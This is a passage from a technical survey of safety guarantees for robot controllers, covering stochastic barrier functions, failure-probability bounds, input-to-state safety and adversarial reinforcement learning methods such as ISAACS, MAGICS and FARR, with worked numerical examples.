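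With $\alpha = 1$ the bound would no longer grow with $K$, but no bound below one can hold forever when eventual failure is certain. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) accordingly cites a result that no suitable supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise never vanishes. One bound in the companion paper, *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019), is a starting value plus a fixed amount per step. If the starting value is 0.05 and each step adds 0.001, the bound reaches one after 950 steps, or 19 seconds at 50 steps a second.

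The example also shows why planning for the average disturbance, a common error in controller design, overestimates the margin. The noise averages zero, and with no noise $h$ would be 1 at the next step. But a push in either direction reduces the margin, so the expected value of $h$ is only 0.96. Cosner and colleagues corrected for this by requiring an extra margin based on the variance of the noise. They simulated a four-legged robot on a path 7 metres long and 1 metre wide, and estimated the noise from 15 minutes of simulated walking. In 50 runs per controller, the corrected controller left the path less often, and by a smaller distance, than one that assumed no noise.

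### Tighter and more general bounds

A better bound for the same system can come from a function that stays small over most of the set and rises steeply near the edge. Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, develop this idea. In the example, one can use $x^4$, which is greater than 1 whenever $x$ is outside the range. Each step increases its expected value by at most $3 \times 0.2^4 = 0.0048$, so from a start in the middle the exit probability is at most $0.0048K$. An exponential function is steeper still and gives a much lower bound:

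| Probability of leaving the range | 5 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
| Bound from the 2023 theorem | 18.5% | 98.3% |
| Bound using $x^4$ | 2.4% | 48% |
| Bound using $e^{-12h}$ | 0.013% | 0.25% |

Fushimi and colleagues found a similar improvement for an upright pendulum that Cosner's group had used. Over 100 steps of 0.01 seconds each, the older method gave a bound of 21.1%, while two of Fushimi's methods gave 0.16% and 0.10%.

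The exponential version also works when $h$ has no maximum, such as when it grows with the distance to an obstacle in open space. Over 300 steps, the bound on the failure probability was 3.00% in one such example and 0.30% in another with four round obstacles. All 200 simulated runs of each example stayed safe. At 95% confidence, 200 safe runs alone rule out only failure probabilities above about 1.5%, so for the four obstacles the proof gives a stronger assurance than the simulations.

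Cosner and colleagues took a different route in 2024 and used the variance of each step. Their method also needs a limit on how far a single step can take the margin below its expected value, which rules out many models with normally distributed noise. Suppose this limit is 1 metre and the variance of each step is at most $\sigma^2$. If the margin starts at $h_0$ metres and its expected value falls by at most $c$ per step, then

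$$P_K \le \left(\frac{v}{\lambda + v}\right)^{\lambda + v} e^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = h_0 - cK, \quad v = \sigma^2 K$$

For example, a margin might start at 8 metres, never exceed 10 metres and fall by at most 1 centimetre per step on average, with a standard deviation of at most 20 centimetres. For 100 steps, this formula gives a bound of 1.6%, compared with 30% from Ville's inequality. For 500 steps, it gives 81%, compared with 70% from Ville's inequality. Since neither method is always better, a designer can calculate both bounds and use the lower figure.

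The 2024 formula does not require $h$ to have a maximum. The 2024 paper applies it to a simplified model of a two-legged robot walking around an obstacle, where the margin is the distance to the obstacle and has no upper limit. The paper compares the resulting bounds with failure rates from 5,000 simulated runs and notes that the bounds are not necessarily tight.

All these calculations assume that the agent knows its state exactly. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) drops this assumption and adds up two risks. The estimated margin may fall below a chosen threshold, or it may stay above the threshold while an estimation error hides a real violation. Raising the threshold makes a hidden violation less likely but a low estimate more likely, so the method picks the threshold that minimizes the total risk. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic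 Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) similarly combines a state estimator with a K-step bound, for linear systems.

Other recent work covers more kinds of models. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) derives bounds for systems in which several next states are possible even when the current state and the random draw are known. For continuous time, *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) looks for conditions that are both necessary and sufficient.

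*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the probability of staying safe, which helps to interpret a poor guarantee. If a designer can prove only that a robot stays safe with probability at least 10%, the robot may be dangerous or the bound may be loose. A proof that the probability is also at most 20% shows that the robot is dangerous.

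In reinforcement learning, the agent often has no model from which to calculate expected margins. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn a barrier function $B$ from data while they train the policy. If $B$ is at most $\eta$ at the start, is at least a higher value $\nu$ in every failure state, and rises by at most $c$ per step on average, the probability of failure within $T$ steps is at most $(\eta + cT)/\nu$. Across seven simulated tasks, they report guaranteed probabilities of safety between 57% (a car on a hill) and 97% (an inverted pendulum), with 87% for a humanoid. In tests, the humanoid policy incurred no safety costs.

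These guarantees hold only with a certain confidence, because the expected changes are estimated from data. The printed formula for $c$ takes a minimum over states, but the theorem needs a value large enough for every state, so the true guarantees could be weaker. The figures also don't mean that training was safe, since there were 923 safety violations while training the humanoid and 105,113 while training a four-legged "ant".

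### Limiting the depth of a violation

*Input-to-state safety* allows the agent to go beyond its limits, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance. The simplest case is a margin that changes at the rate

$$h' = -\alpha h + d$$

where $d$ is the disturbance and $\alpha > 0$ describes the controller. When $h$ is positive, the controller lets the margin shrink at a rate of $\alpha h$. When $h$ is negative, the controller pushes it back up, and it pushes harder the deeper the violation is.

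Suppose $\alpha = 2$ and $d$ stays between −0.5 and 0.5. At $h = -0.25$, the controller raises the margin at a rate of 0.5, which cancels the worst disturbance. A margin that starts above −0.25 therefore never falls below it. In general, this lower bound is minus the largest disturbance divided by $\alpha$.

If the margin starts at 1 and the disturbance stays at −0.5, then $h(t) = -0.25 + 1.25e^{-2t}$, which becomes negative after about 0.8 seconds. If the disturbance stops when the margin is −0.25, the violation shrinks to about 0.034 within a second. But it never reaches zero, so an agent that has to get back inside its limits needs a controller that aims for a slightly positive margin.

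This guarantee weakens gradually as disturbances exceed the planned size, unlike an invariance proof. A disturbance twice as large as planned doubles the possible violation to 0.5, as long as the equation still holds.

The equation must also hold outside the limits, so the agent must still be able to raise its margin there. A robot that is already toppling beyond recovery cannot do this. The agent in the earlier example whose state doubles at every step cannot do it either if the disturbance can reach 0.6, which means its violation has no maximum depth.

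Cosner and colleagues give a version for discrete-time systems. Suppose the expected margin after each step is at least $\alpha$ times the current margin $h$, and the actual margin is never more than $\delta$ below the expected one. Then a margin that starts at zero or above never falls below $-\delta/(1-\alpha)$, which is −100 for $\alpha = 0.99$ and $\delta = 1$. This bound is very pessimistic for random noise. In their test system $x_{k+1} = 0.99x_k + d_k$, with disturbances drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the margin typically ends up within about 4 of zero. Getting close to −100 would take hundreds of the worst disturbances in a row.

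A designer can therefore combine the two approaches and bound the probability that a violation exceeds a given depth within $K$ steps. The 2023 theorem of Cosner and colleagues also covers this case, even when the noise is unbounded and violations have no maximum depth. In the example with $h = 1 - x^2$, tolerating values of $h$ down to −1 reduces the five-step bound from 18.5% to 9.6%.

### When the guarantees are useful

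A K-step bound on the probability of failure is most useful for a short task with well-understood random disturbances, such as a ten-second landing. For a warehouse robot that runs all day, the same method may show only that the probability of failure is at most 99%. This provides no practical assurance, since the robot could be almost certain to fail or almost perfectly safe. Dividing the day into short tasks does not solve the problem, because the risk accumulates across tasks. If each delivery has a 0.1% chance of failure and deliveries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 deliveries is 63%.

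Probability bounds also depend on the assumed distribution. An opponent who waits until the robot is off balance and then pushes does not produce independent random disturbances, so the bounds do not apply. Input-to-state safety covers such an opponent if the pushes are limited in size.

A bound on how far the agent can go past the limit is useful when a small violation does little harm. A car that drifts 25 centimetres over a lane marking can usually steer back, but a robot that goes 25 centimetres over the edge of a cliff will fall. If there is enough space, the designer can set the limit 25 centimetres before the edge, so the largest possible violation still ends on solid ground. On a path with a drop on both sides, these margins take up 50 centimetres, so they don't fit on a narrower path. After a collision or a fall, the equation for $h$ may no longer describe how the robot moves, in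 which case it can't guarantee a return towards the limit.

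## Training a controller against a learned adversary

Solving the Isaacs equation on a grid requires storing a safety value for every grid point. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) did this for a simulated race car with five state variables: two position coordinates, speed, heading and steering angle. The grid had roughly 39 points per variable, or about 91 million values, and took up 0.7 gigabytes. At that resolution, a sixth variable would raise the memory to about 27 gigabytes and a seventh to about a terabyte. The Go2 robot has 36 state variables, so even ten points for each would require $10^{36}$ values. According to Ganai and colleagues, engineers have used such grids in practice on systems with at most six variables.

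Adversarial reinforcement learning replaces the grid with neural networks trained on simulated experience. Hsu and colleagues' networks for the race car had 69,634 parameters, while the grid had over a thousand times as many values. But a network only approximates the safety value, and its errors can be large in states that were rare in training.

### One round of training

The method trains three networks together. The *critic* $Q(x,u,d)$ estimates the safety value when the agent takes action $u$ in state $x$ and disturbance $d$ occurs. The controller picks the action and the adversary picks the disturbance. In SAC-RIS, the algorithm of Li, Hu and colleagues, a training round for these networks has four steps:

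1. **Simulate.** The controller and the adversary each make a choice in state $x$, and a simulator computes the next state $x'$. The program stores the result in a memory of past steps.
2. **Update the critic.** The program draws a random batch of stored steps and computes a target for each one: $$y = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\{g(x),\; Q(x',u',d')\}$$ Here $u'$ and $d'$ are the choices that the present controller and adversary would make in $x'$. The program then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between $Q(x,u,d)$ and $y$.
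3. **Update the controller.** The program adjusts the controller so that its actions get higher values from the critic.
4. **Update the adversary.** The program adjusts the adversary so that its disturbances get lower values from the critic.

Suppose the lowest corner of a robot's torso is 20 centimetres above the failure height, and the critic estimates that the margin will later drop to 5 centimetres. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $0.01 \times 20 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.15$ centimetres. If the critic's current estimate for this state is 8 centimetres, the update lowers it towards 5.15. Over many updates, low values spread backwards from falls to the states that lead to them.

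The target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, so every update to the critic also shifts its targets. To limit this effect, the program computes targets with a second copy of the critic that changes more slowly.

In the Isaacs equation, the disturbance moves second. Hsu and colleagues approximate this order by updating the critic and the adversary several times for each update of the controller, so that the adversary can adapt to a nearly fixed controller.

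### Why the recursion needs a discount

On a grid, the undiscounted recursion converges to the correct values if it starts from the safety margins. A neural network critic starts from arbitrary values and makes errors as it learns, and without a discount some of these errors can be permanent. Suppose a robot can stand still indefinitely with a margin of 1, but the critic estimates the value of this state as −5. The undiscounted update gives $\min\{1, -5\} = -5$, so the estimate never improves.

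The discounted recursion is

$$V_\gamma(x) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} V_\gamma\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first update changes the estimate from −5 to −4.4, the second changes it to −3.86, and each further update brings it closer to 1.

Li, Hu and colleagues prove that this works in general. If two sets of estimates differ by at most $e$ at every state, they differ by at most $\gamma e$ after one update, because taking minimums and maximums cannot enlarge a difference and the factor $\gamma$ shrinks it. The recursion is therefore a *contraction*, so it has exactly one solution, which repeated updates approach from any starting point. Reducing the error to below 1% of its initial value takes at most 44 updates with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

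The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each state. Updating a neural network for one state also changes its estimates for others, so training can still go wrong.

### Why the discounted value is too optimistic

Discounting can make the solution overstate safety, but never understate it. Substituting the true safety value $V$ into the right-hand side of the discounted recursion gives $(1-\gamma)g + \gamma V$, because $V$ satisfies the undiscounted recursion. This is at least $V$, since the safety value never exceeds the present margin $g$. The first update therefore lowers no value. Higher inputs never lead to lower outputs, so later updates cannot lower the values either. The values converge to $V_\gamma$, so $V_\gamma \ge V$ at every state.

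The exact discounted solution thus labels every robustly safe state as safe, but it may give the same label to a state that is already lost. Suppose a state has a margin of 1 and leads, whatever the agent does, to a permanent margin of −0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its discounted value is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-0.1) = 0.01$$

The value is positive, so the state counts as safe even though failure is certain one step later. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the value is −0.089, and the state is correctly labeled unsafe.

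A higher discount factor only makes the problem appear further from the failure. If the margin stays at 1 for $k$ steps and then drops permanently to $-m$, the discounted value is $1 - \gamma^k(1+m)$. The table shows the smallest $k$ for which this value is positive.

| Discount factor | Final margin −0.1 | Final margin −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 step | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 10 steps | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 96 steps | 693 steps |

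Li, Hu and colleagues show that $V_\gamma$ approaches the true value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If there are finitely many states, some discount factor below 1 labels them all correctly, but a designer can't tell which factor is high enough without knowing the true values. In a continuous problem, there can be lost states with true values arbitrarily close to zero, and then every factor below 1 may mislabel some of them. A designer can also require a small positive value before counting a state as safe, but this rejects some safe states.

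Another way of discounting avoids the wrong labels but has its own problem. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, print a recursion that, without its term for reaching a goal, is

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{(1-\gamma)\,g(x),\; \gamma \max_{u} \min_{d} V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives the lost state a value of −0.009, which has the correct sign. However, it gives every robustly safe state a value of exactly zero, so a tiny estimation error can change the label. The loss function used in training has the more common, optimistic form.

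Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine safety and reward in a single value function. Roughly, a state's value is the smaller of its task value and its safety value, so a policy gains nothing from rewards that exceed the safety value. The safety part still uses the common discounted recursion. The example above is a counterexample to their remark that this recursion gives a negative value to states where failure is inevitable. Their lemma proves only that the safety value cannot exceed the present margin.

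Rao and colleagues' main safety theorem doesn't solve this problem either, because it assumes that the critic gives clearly negative values to actions that can take the agent out of the robust safe set. Under that assumption, once learning has reached a value function whose policy is safe, the idealised learning process keeps the policy safe. If the state in the example also had a safe action, the fatal action would still get a value of 0.01, which violates the assumption. They also multiply the margins by a large constant, but this cannot make a positive value negative.

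The assumption also covers a second source of optimism. The recursion averages over random next states, so if the next state has value 1 with 99% probability and −10 with 1% probability, the average is 0.89, which looks safe.

### Adding a task

A controller that only maximizes the safety value stays as far from danger as it can, so it may never complete its task. SAC-RIS therefore trains a separate task policy to maximize reward subject to $Q(x,u,d) \ge 0$, where $d$ is the adversary's choice. Training applies this constraint through a penalty whose weight rises while the average $Q$ over the sampled states is negative. A very safe state can offset a dangerous one in this average, so training does not strictly enforce the constraint at every state.

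Li, Hu and colleagues tested SAC-RIS on two simulated tasks. In the first, a cart had to reach a target quickly while keeping a pole within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright. In the second, a drone had to follow a circle while staying between heights of 0.5 and 1.5. Disturbances to the cart's drive force and the drone's motors could be up to half as strong as the controls. One comparison algorithm used a cost budget, and another estimated the viability kernel but ignored disturbances.

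The researchers trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds and tested all of them against the adversary from SAC-RIS. SAC-RIS ended with no violations, while the other two algorithms violated the limits substantially. Without disturbances, SAC-RIS again had no violations and earned rewards similar to those of the other two on these tasks.

SAC-RIS violated the limits considerably during training. The critic learns where failure begins partly from examples of failure, and the adversary is rewarded for causing them. Li, Hu and colleagues therefore recommend training in a simulator, not on real equipment.

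Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version of their combined method, called JointSAC, on 11 simulated tasks with adversarial disturbances, running 1,500 evaluations per task. JointSAC's highest average safety cost on any task was 0.03, for a one-legged hopper. On that task, a safety filter had no safety cost but earned about a third of JointSAC's reward, 1,170 against 3,267. On a two-legged walker, a budget-based method earned a higher average reward than JointSAC, 3,963 against 2,870, but had an average safety cost of 0.25. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee does not strictly hold once neural networks replace exact values.

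### Training against past adversaries

A controller that trains only against the latest adversary can forget how to handle earlier ones. For example, a car's controller may learn to resist pushes to the left. The adversary then switches to pushing the car to the right, and as the controller adapts, it becomes vulnerable to leftward pushes again.

ISAACS reduces this risk by keeping a *leaderboard* of past controllers and adversaries. Hsu and colleagues first train a controller without disturbances, then an adversary against that fixed controller, and finally both together. At the start of each simulated run, the program draws an opponent from the leaderboard, with a higher probability for adversaries that have caused more failures. Periodically, it adds the latest controller and adversary, plays them against the stored ones, and drops the worst performer on each side if the leaderboard is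 full.

In the race car simulation, the car had to avoid box-shaped obstacles, stay on a road 1.2 metres wide and not turn sideways. Controllers trained without disturbances, or with random ones, got worse quickly as the disturbance bound rose. ISAACS was much more robust and, when trained with the largest bound, came close to the grid solution.

Random disturbances are a poor substitute for an adversary because they rarely push in the same harmful direction for long. If it takes 20 consecutive pushes to the left to force a car off the road, and each random push is equally likely to go left or right, a given run of 20 pushes has about a one-in-a-million chance of going entirely left. An adversary can learn to produce this sequence every time.

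Hsu and colleagues also used the grid to check the critic, which had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%, so most of its errors were on the cautious side. The exact solution of the discounted recursion is optimistic, but a trained critic also has approximation errors and estimates values for an imperfect controller, which can make its estimates too low.

### Does the training converge?

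Li, Hu and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version of their method with finitely many states, actions and disturbances. Each round first computes the exact discounted value of the present controller against its worst adversary. It then changes the controller to choose, at every state, the action with the best worst-case value. The new controller is at least as good as the old one at every state:

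$$V^{\pi_k} \le V^{\pi_{k+1}} \le V_\gamma$$

Here $V^{\pi_k}$ is the discounted value of the controller in round $k$. The values never fall between rounds and converge to $V_\gamma$, so the set of states labelled safe never shrinks, although for the reason above it may end up slightly too large.

SAC-RIS does not meet the conditions of this theorem because it uses neural networks and updates the controller before the adversary has found its best response. The closest check on the full method is the double integrator, where the learned region closely matched the exact one.

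When the controller and the adversary learn at the same time, they can drive each other away from a good solution. Suppose the controller has a single parameter $\theta$, the adversary has a single parameter $\psi$, and the safety value is

$$J(\theta, \psi) = \theta^2 + 2\theta\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\psi^2$$

The controller is trained to raise $J$ and the adversary to lower it. The adversary's best response to any $\theta$ is $\psi = -2\theta$, which makes the value $-\theta^2$, so the controller should choose $\theta = 0$. But if both follow their gradients in small steps at the same speed, $\theta$ and $\psi$ spiral away from zero. They converge to zero if the adversary learns more than twice as fast as the controller.

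Wang and colleagues build MAGICS on this effect. The adversary learns faster than the controller by a fixed ratio, and the critic's updates take into account how the controller and the adversary would respond to a change in the critic. In the version based on soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm that SAC-RIS and ISAACS also use, calculating these responses makes a full critic update take about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one. An approximation lowers this to about 1.8 times.

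Wang and colleagues prove that MAGICS converges to a *local* equilibrium with probability one if training starts close enough to it. At such an equilibrium, no small change to the adversary makes it more harmful, and no small change to the controller helps once the adversary has responded. The theorem assumes smooth functions, random errors that average out to zero, suitably shrinking step sizes, an adversary that learns sufficiently faster than the controller, and a critic that learns much more slowly than either. They also show that, if the adversary learns fast enough relative to the controller, non-equilibrium points where the gradients vanish are unstable, so small random errors can move training away from them.

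The result does not show that training from random initial parameters will get close to an equilibrium. It also does not show that the equilibrium is a good one, since a very different adversary might still defeat the controller. The theorem applies to the exact critic update, while the soft actor-critic experiments use the approximation, which takes less computation. Even perfect convergence would leave the errors caused by the discount and the limited capacity of the networks.

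In a simulated running task, the MAGICS controller earned an average reward of 972 against the MAGICS adversary, compared with 361 for a baseline whose networks all learned at the same speed. These figures are for versions based on a simpler learning algorithm than soft actor-critic.

Wang and colleagues also compared MAGICS with ISAACS on a real Go2 robot, after training both controllers in simulation for 1.5 million steps with pulling forces of up to 50 newtons. During the test, both ran inside a safety filter based on the learned value, a use that Oh and colleagues also develop. A person pulled the robot from different angles. The robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds with MAGICS, under forces that peaked above 120 newtons, but fell with ISAACS, even though the peak force was below 120 newtons.

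The test shows that training in simulation can carry over to a real robot with 36 state variables. It is weaker evidence about which method is better, because a person cannot pull exactly the same way twice and the paper gives no success rate over many trials. The peak forces were also more than twice the 50-newton training bound, so even an exact solution for that bound would not have guaranteed that the robot stayed up.

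### When the learned adversary is not the worst one

A controller's true safety value is its value against the worst possible adversary. Any particular adversary $\hat\mu$ can only match this value or give a higher one:

$$\min_{\mu} V^{\pi,\mu}(x) \;\le\; V^{\pi,\hat\mu}(x)$$

Here $V^{\pi,\mu}(x)$ is the smallest margin that occurs when controller $\pi$ runs against adversary $\mu$. Hsu and colleagues point out that a poorly trained controller makes the estimate too cautious, while a poorly trained adversary can make a dangerous state look safe. Passing a test against the learned adversary is therefore evidence of safety but does not prove it.

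Testing against a learned adversary can miss failures that worst-case disturbances would cause. The race car problem had only five variables, few enough to compute the worst-case disturbances on a grid. Against these disturbances, the ISAACS controller failed from 10.4% of the states that the best controller could have kept safe. Hsu and colleagues then simulated their controller against the learned adversary from every state where it failed in the worst case. The car stayed safe from 12% of these states, so a test with this adversary alone would have missed the danger there.

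One remedy is to test each controller against adversaries from other training runs. Wang and colleagues did this with a pendulum that the controller had to swing up and hold upright. They tested MAGICS, the baseline, and a simplified MAGICS that kept the fast adversary but used ordinary critic updates. The table shows how often each controller won in the versions based on soft actor-critic.

| Controller | Against the MAGICS adversary | Against the simplified version's adversary | Against the baseline adversary |
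|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 66.5% | 63.25% | 80.75% |
| Simplified MAGICS | 51.5% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Baseline | 61.25% | 60.25% | 80.25% |

The baseline controller lost about 20% of its games against its own adversary but nearly 40% against each of the others. Testing it only against the adversary it trained with would have underestimated its failure rate by half. Even the MAGICS controller did slightly worse against the simplified version's adversary than against its own.

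A more demanding test is to freeze the finished controller and train new adversaries against it from scratch. Training them is easier than the original problem because the controller no longer changes. Using several random seeds and network sizes makes it less likely that all the adversaries miss the same weakness. If any adversary causes a failure, the controller is unsafe from that starting state in the simulator, but even if none does, it may still have a weakness they didn't find.

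Only a check that covers every allowed disturbance can rule out a stronger adversary that could make the controller fail. Hsu and colleagues calculate a region containing every state a car could reach under those disturbances while following a fallback plan based on the learned controller. If this region contains no failure states, the car is safe for the length of the plan, even if the learned adversary was weak. The proof depends on an accurate model, a correct disturbance bound and valid limits on the calculation's approximation errors.

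Hsu and colleagues tested this check on 395 starting states, using worst-case disturbances from the grid. When the check covered the next 50 steps (five seconds), the car stayed safe in every run. A check that simulated only the learned adversary kept the car safe in 99% of runs and overrode the task policy less often.

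## Deciding how strong a disturbance to plan for

The designer has to choose the disturbance bound that a guarantee assumes. The car in the earlier example can brake at 10 metres per second squared but loses part of that on ice. For each loss the designer might plan for, the table shows how far the car must stay from a possible obstacle when travelling at 20 metres per second, and what happens if the real loss is 5 metres per second squared.

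| Planned loss of braking (m/s²) | Distance kept | Outcome if the real loss is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m | Crash at 14 m/s |
| 2 | 25 m | Crash at 12 m/s |
| 5 | 40 m | Stops just in time |
| 8 | 100 m | Stops with 60 m to spare |
| 10 | No distance is enough | The plan forbids driving |

If the disturbance bound is too low, the safety guarantee fails on real ice, but a bound that is too high makes the car's driving too cautious to be useful. With a bound of 10, no state in which the car is moving is safe.

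A high bound also causes problems in adversarial training. If the adversary is strong enough to make the agent fail whatever the agent does, it will learn to do so every time. All policies then get the same score, so the agent has nothing to learn from, and it never practises on the milder disturbances it could have survived.

### Restricting the adversary to solvable problems

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, let the adversary propose impossible conditions but penalize it for doing so. Their method is known as FARR. For each run, the adversary picks a condition $\theta$, such as a wind strength, which the agent cannot observe directly. The condition counts as feasible if a policy trained for it alone can earn an average return of at least $\lambda$, a threshold that the designer sets. The controller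 $\pi$ tries to raise the following score, and the adversary tries to lower it:

$$U^\lambda(\pi,\theta) = \begin{cases} U(\pi,\theta) & \text{if } \max_{\pi'} U(\pi',\theta) \ge \lambda \\ C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $U$ is the ordinary expected return and $C$ is a large positive number, so an impossible condition is the worst choice for the adversary.

One test problem for FARR is a small platform surrounded by lava. The agent loses 1 point per step, for up to 20 steps, until it reaches a goal that it cannot see. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the run ends. The adversary places the goal and may put it in the lava. With ordinary adversarial training, the adversary always put the goal in the lava, and the agent learned to jump in immediately, since searching for all 20 steps would have lost it 20 points. Placing the goal at random had the same effect, because most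 possible positions were in the lava. With $\lambda = -10$, FARR discouraged the adversary from placing the goal in lava, and the agent learned to search the platform.

Lanier and colleagues also tested three simulated robots that had to run, hop or walk while horizontal forces pushed them. The adversary chose the probability distribution of the forces. Ordinary adversarial training consistently failed because the adversary chose forces that made progress virtually impossible. FARR learned policies that coped with the feasible forces at all three thresholds tested for each robot. Training under random conditions did about as well only in some cases.

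To find out which conditions are feasible, the method trains a separate policy for each one it considers, which takes a lot of computation. If a policy fails to learn to handle a hard but solvable condition, the method treats that condition as impossible and stops the adversary from using it. The controller then gets no practice on some of the hardest conditions it could have handled.

Even a perfect feasibility test would show only that each condition has a safe policy, not that one policy is safe in all of them. For example, the robot that has to lean before it can detect a push can survive pushes from one side if it is trained only for that side, because it can always lean that way. Pushes from the left and pushes from the right are therefore each feasible, but no single policy can guarantee survival in both conditions.

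So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, make the range of solvable conditions part of the objective:

$$\max_{\Theta' \subseteq \Theta} |\Theta'| \quad \text{such that one policy avoids failure for every } \theta \in \Theta'$$

A condition $\theta$ now fixes the starting state, the physics and the failure set for a whole run. The policy may depend on $\theta$, which removes the leaning-robot problem. But the agent then has to know $\theta$, for example how slippery the road is.

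Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, assumes that the same actions under the same condition always have the same result. One safe run therefore shows that a condition is solvable, at least for the length of the run. A crash shows much less, since a better policy might have avoided it. The method trains a classifier on a mixture of conditions that the agent has solved at least once and conditions from recent runs. An ideal classifier would give a condition the score

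$$q(\theta) = \frac{\alpha\, p_D(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, p^\pi(\theta)\, \rho(\theta)}{\alpha\, p_D(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, \rho(\theta)}$$

where $p_D$ is the density of solved conditions, $\rho$ is the density of conditions in recent runs, $p^\pi$ is the current policy's success rate and $\alpha$ is the share of solved conditions in the mixture. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a condition that no policy can solve scores 0. If the agent once solved a condition but now always fails at it, the score is 0.5 when the two densities are equal, which just meets the threshold for counting as solvable. The agent's lapse therefore does not remove the condition from the solvable set. A trained network only approximates these scores.

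In most of the tests, 88% of training runs started from conditions that the classifier considered unsolvable, in case the improving policy could now solve them. Another 10% started from a list of solved conditions on which the policy had done badly, and 2% started from the original distribution. Some of the 88% were wasted on impossible conditions, but when So and colleagues left out this exploration on a driving task, the agent learned to handle far fewer hard conditions. Without the list of solved conditions, training became unstable.

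The method solved over 50% more of the difficult conditions than the best earlier method. In one task, a one-legged robot could start above a small gap between two platforms, where only a special recovery move prevented a fall. The method gradually shifted a third of its training runs to the gap and solved it. An adversary that chose one condition per run without testing feasibility came second on difficult conditions in three of five tasks, but it also failed on more easy conditions than any other method. These comparisons count only conditions that at least one method solved, because the full set of solvable conditions is unknown.

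This approach can show which combinations of speed and road surface a car can handle, but it does not cover an opponent who chooses a new push at every step. If the physics are random, one safe run might be luck, so the classifier would no longer have reliable examples.

### Raising the bound in stages

A designer can also start with weak disturbances and make them stronger as the controller improves. *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this without a learned adversary. The method first solves the Isaacs equation on a grid for each of several disturbance bounds. During training, it picks one of these solutions at random for each run and applies the disturbance that pushes the state towards failure fastest according to that solution. Strong disturbances become more likely over time.

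Their main test was a simulated drone with 12 state variables. This is too many for a grid, so they used only the six that describe its orientation and rotation. They calculated 21 solutions, with disturbance bounds from zero to twice the drone's maximum control torque. The table shows the average number of steps the drone flew before crashing, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Training | Worst-case disturbance, random bound | Random disturbance | Constant disturbance |
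|---|---|---|---|
| Staged bounds | 702 | 901 | 677 |
| No adversary | 287 | 968 | 638 |
| One learned adversary | 253 | 738 | 313 |
| Several learned adversaries | 257 | 802 | 675 |

The large advantage in the first column comes from a test that used the same disturbances as the staged training. Under random disturbances, the controller trained without an adversary flew longest. Each figure is an average over only 30 flights, and flight lengths varied by hundreds of steps, so the small differences in the last two columns could be due to chance.

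Gradually raising the bound gives the controller time to learn before the disturbances become severe, but the designer still has to decide where to stop. Ten of the 21 bounds exceeded the maximum control torque, and at those levels no policy can guarantee safety.

Hu and colleagues also had one wheeled robot defend a target against another. Their defender caught a computer-controlled attacker in six of seven games, while two controllers trained against learned adversaries caught it in four and five. Against a human driver, their defender won four of seven games, and the other two controllers won two and three. Their defender started every game from a position where perfect play would have guaranteed a capture. Training used a single type of attacker, so this experiment does not test the benefit of stages.

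### Making the adversary pay for force

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, give the adversary a reason not to use more force than it needs. Their method, CoDRA, trains the adversary to maximize the ratio

$$J = \frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \lVert w_k \rVert^2\right]}$$

Here $c_{k+1}$ is the cost of a step, which grows as the system moves away from its target, and $w_k$ is the disturbance. The controller tries to make the ratio smaller. Taking logarithms shows what the adversary gains from changing its parameters $\phi$:

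$$\nabla_\phi \ln J = \frac{\nabla_\phi J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla_\phi J_2}{J_2}$$

A larger disturbance helps the adversary only if it raises the cost by a greater percentage than it raises the squared force. Doubling every push quadruples the squared force, so if the cost only triples, the ratio of cost to squared force falls and the adversary does better with the weaker pushes. The stronger pushes are worth using if, for example, they topple the system and the cost rises tenfold.

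If the system has some cost even without a disturbance, the ratio grows without limit as the disturbing force approaches zero, so the adversary could score well by doing almost nothing. Lee and Lee weaken this incentive by adding 1 to each denominator in the training updates. They also cap the force during training, so the method still relies on a bound.

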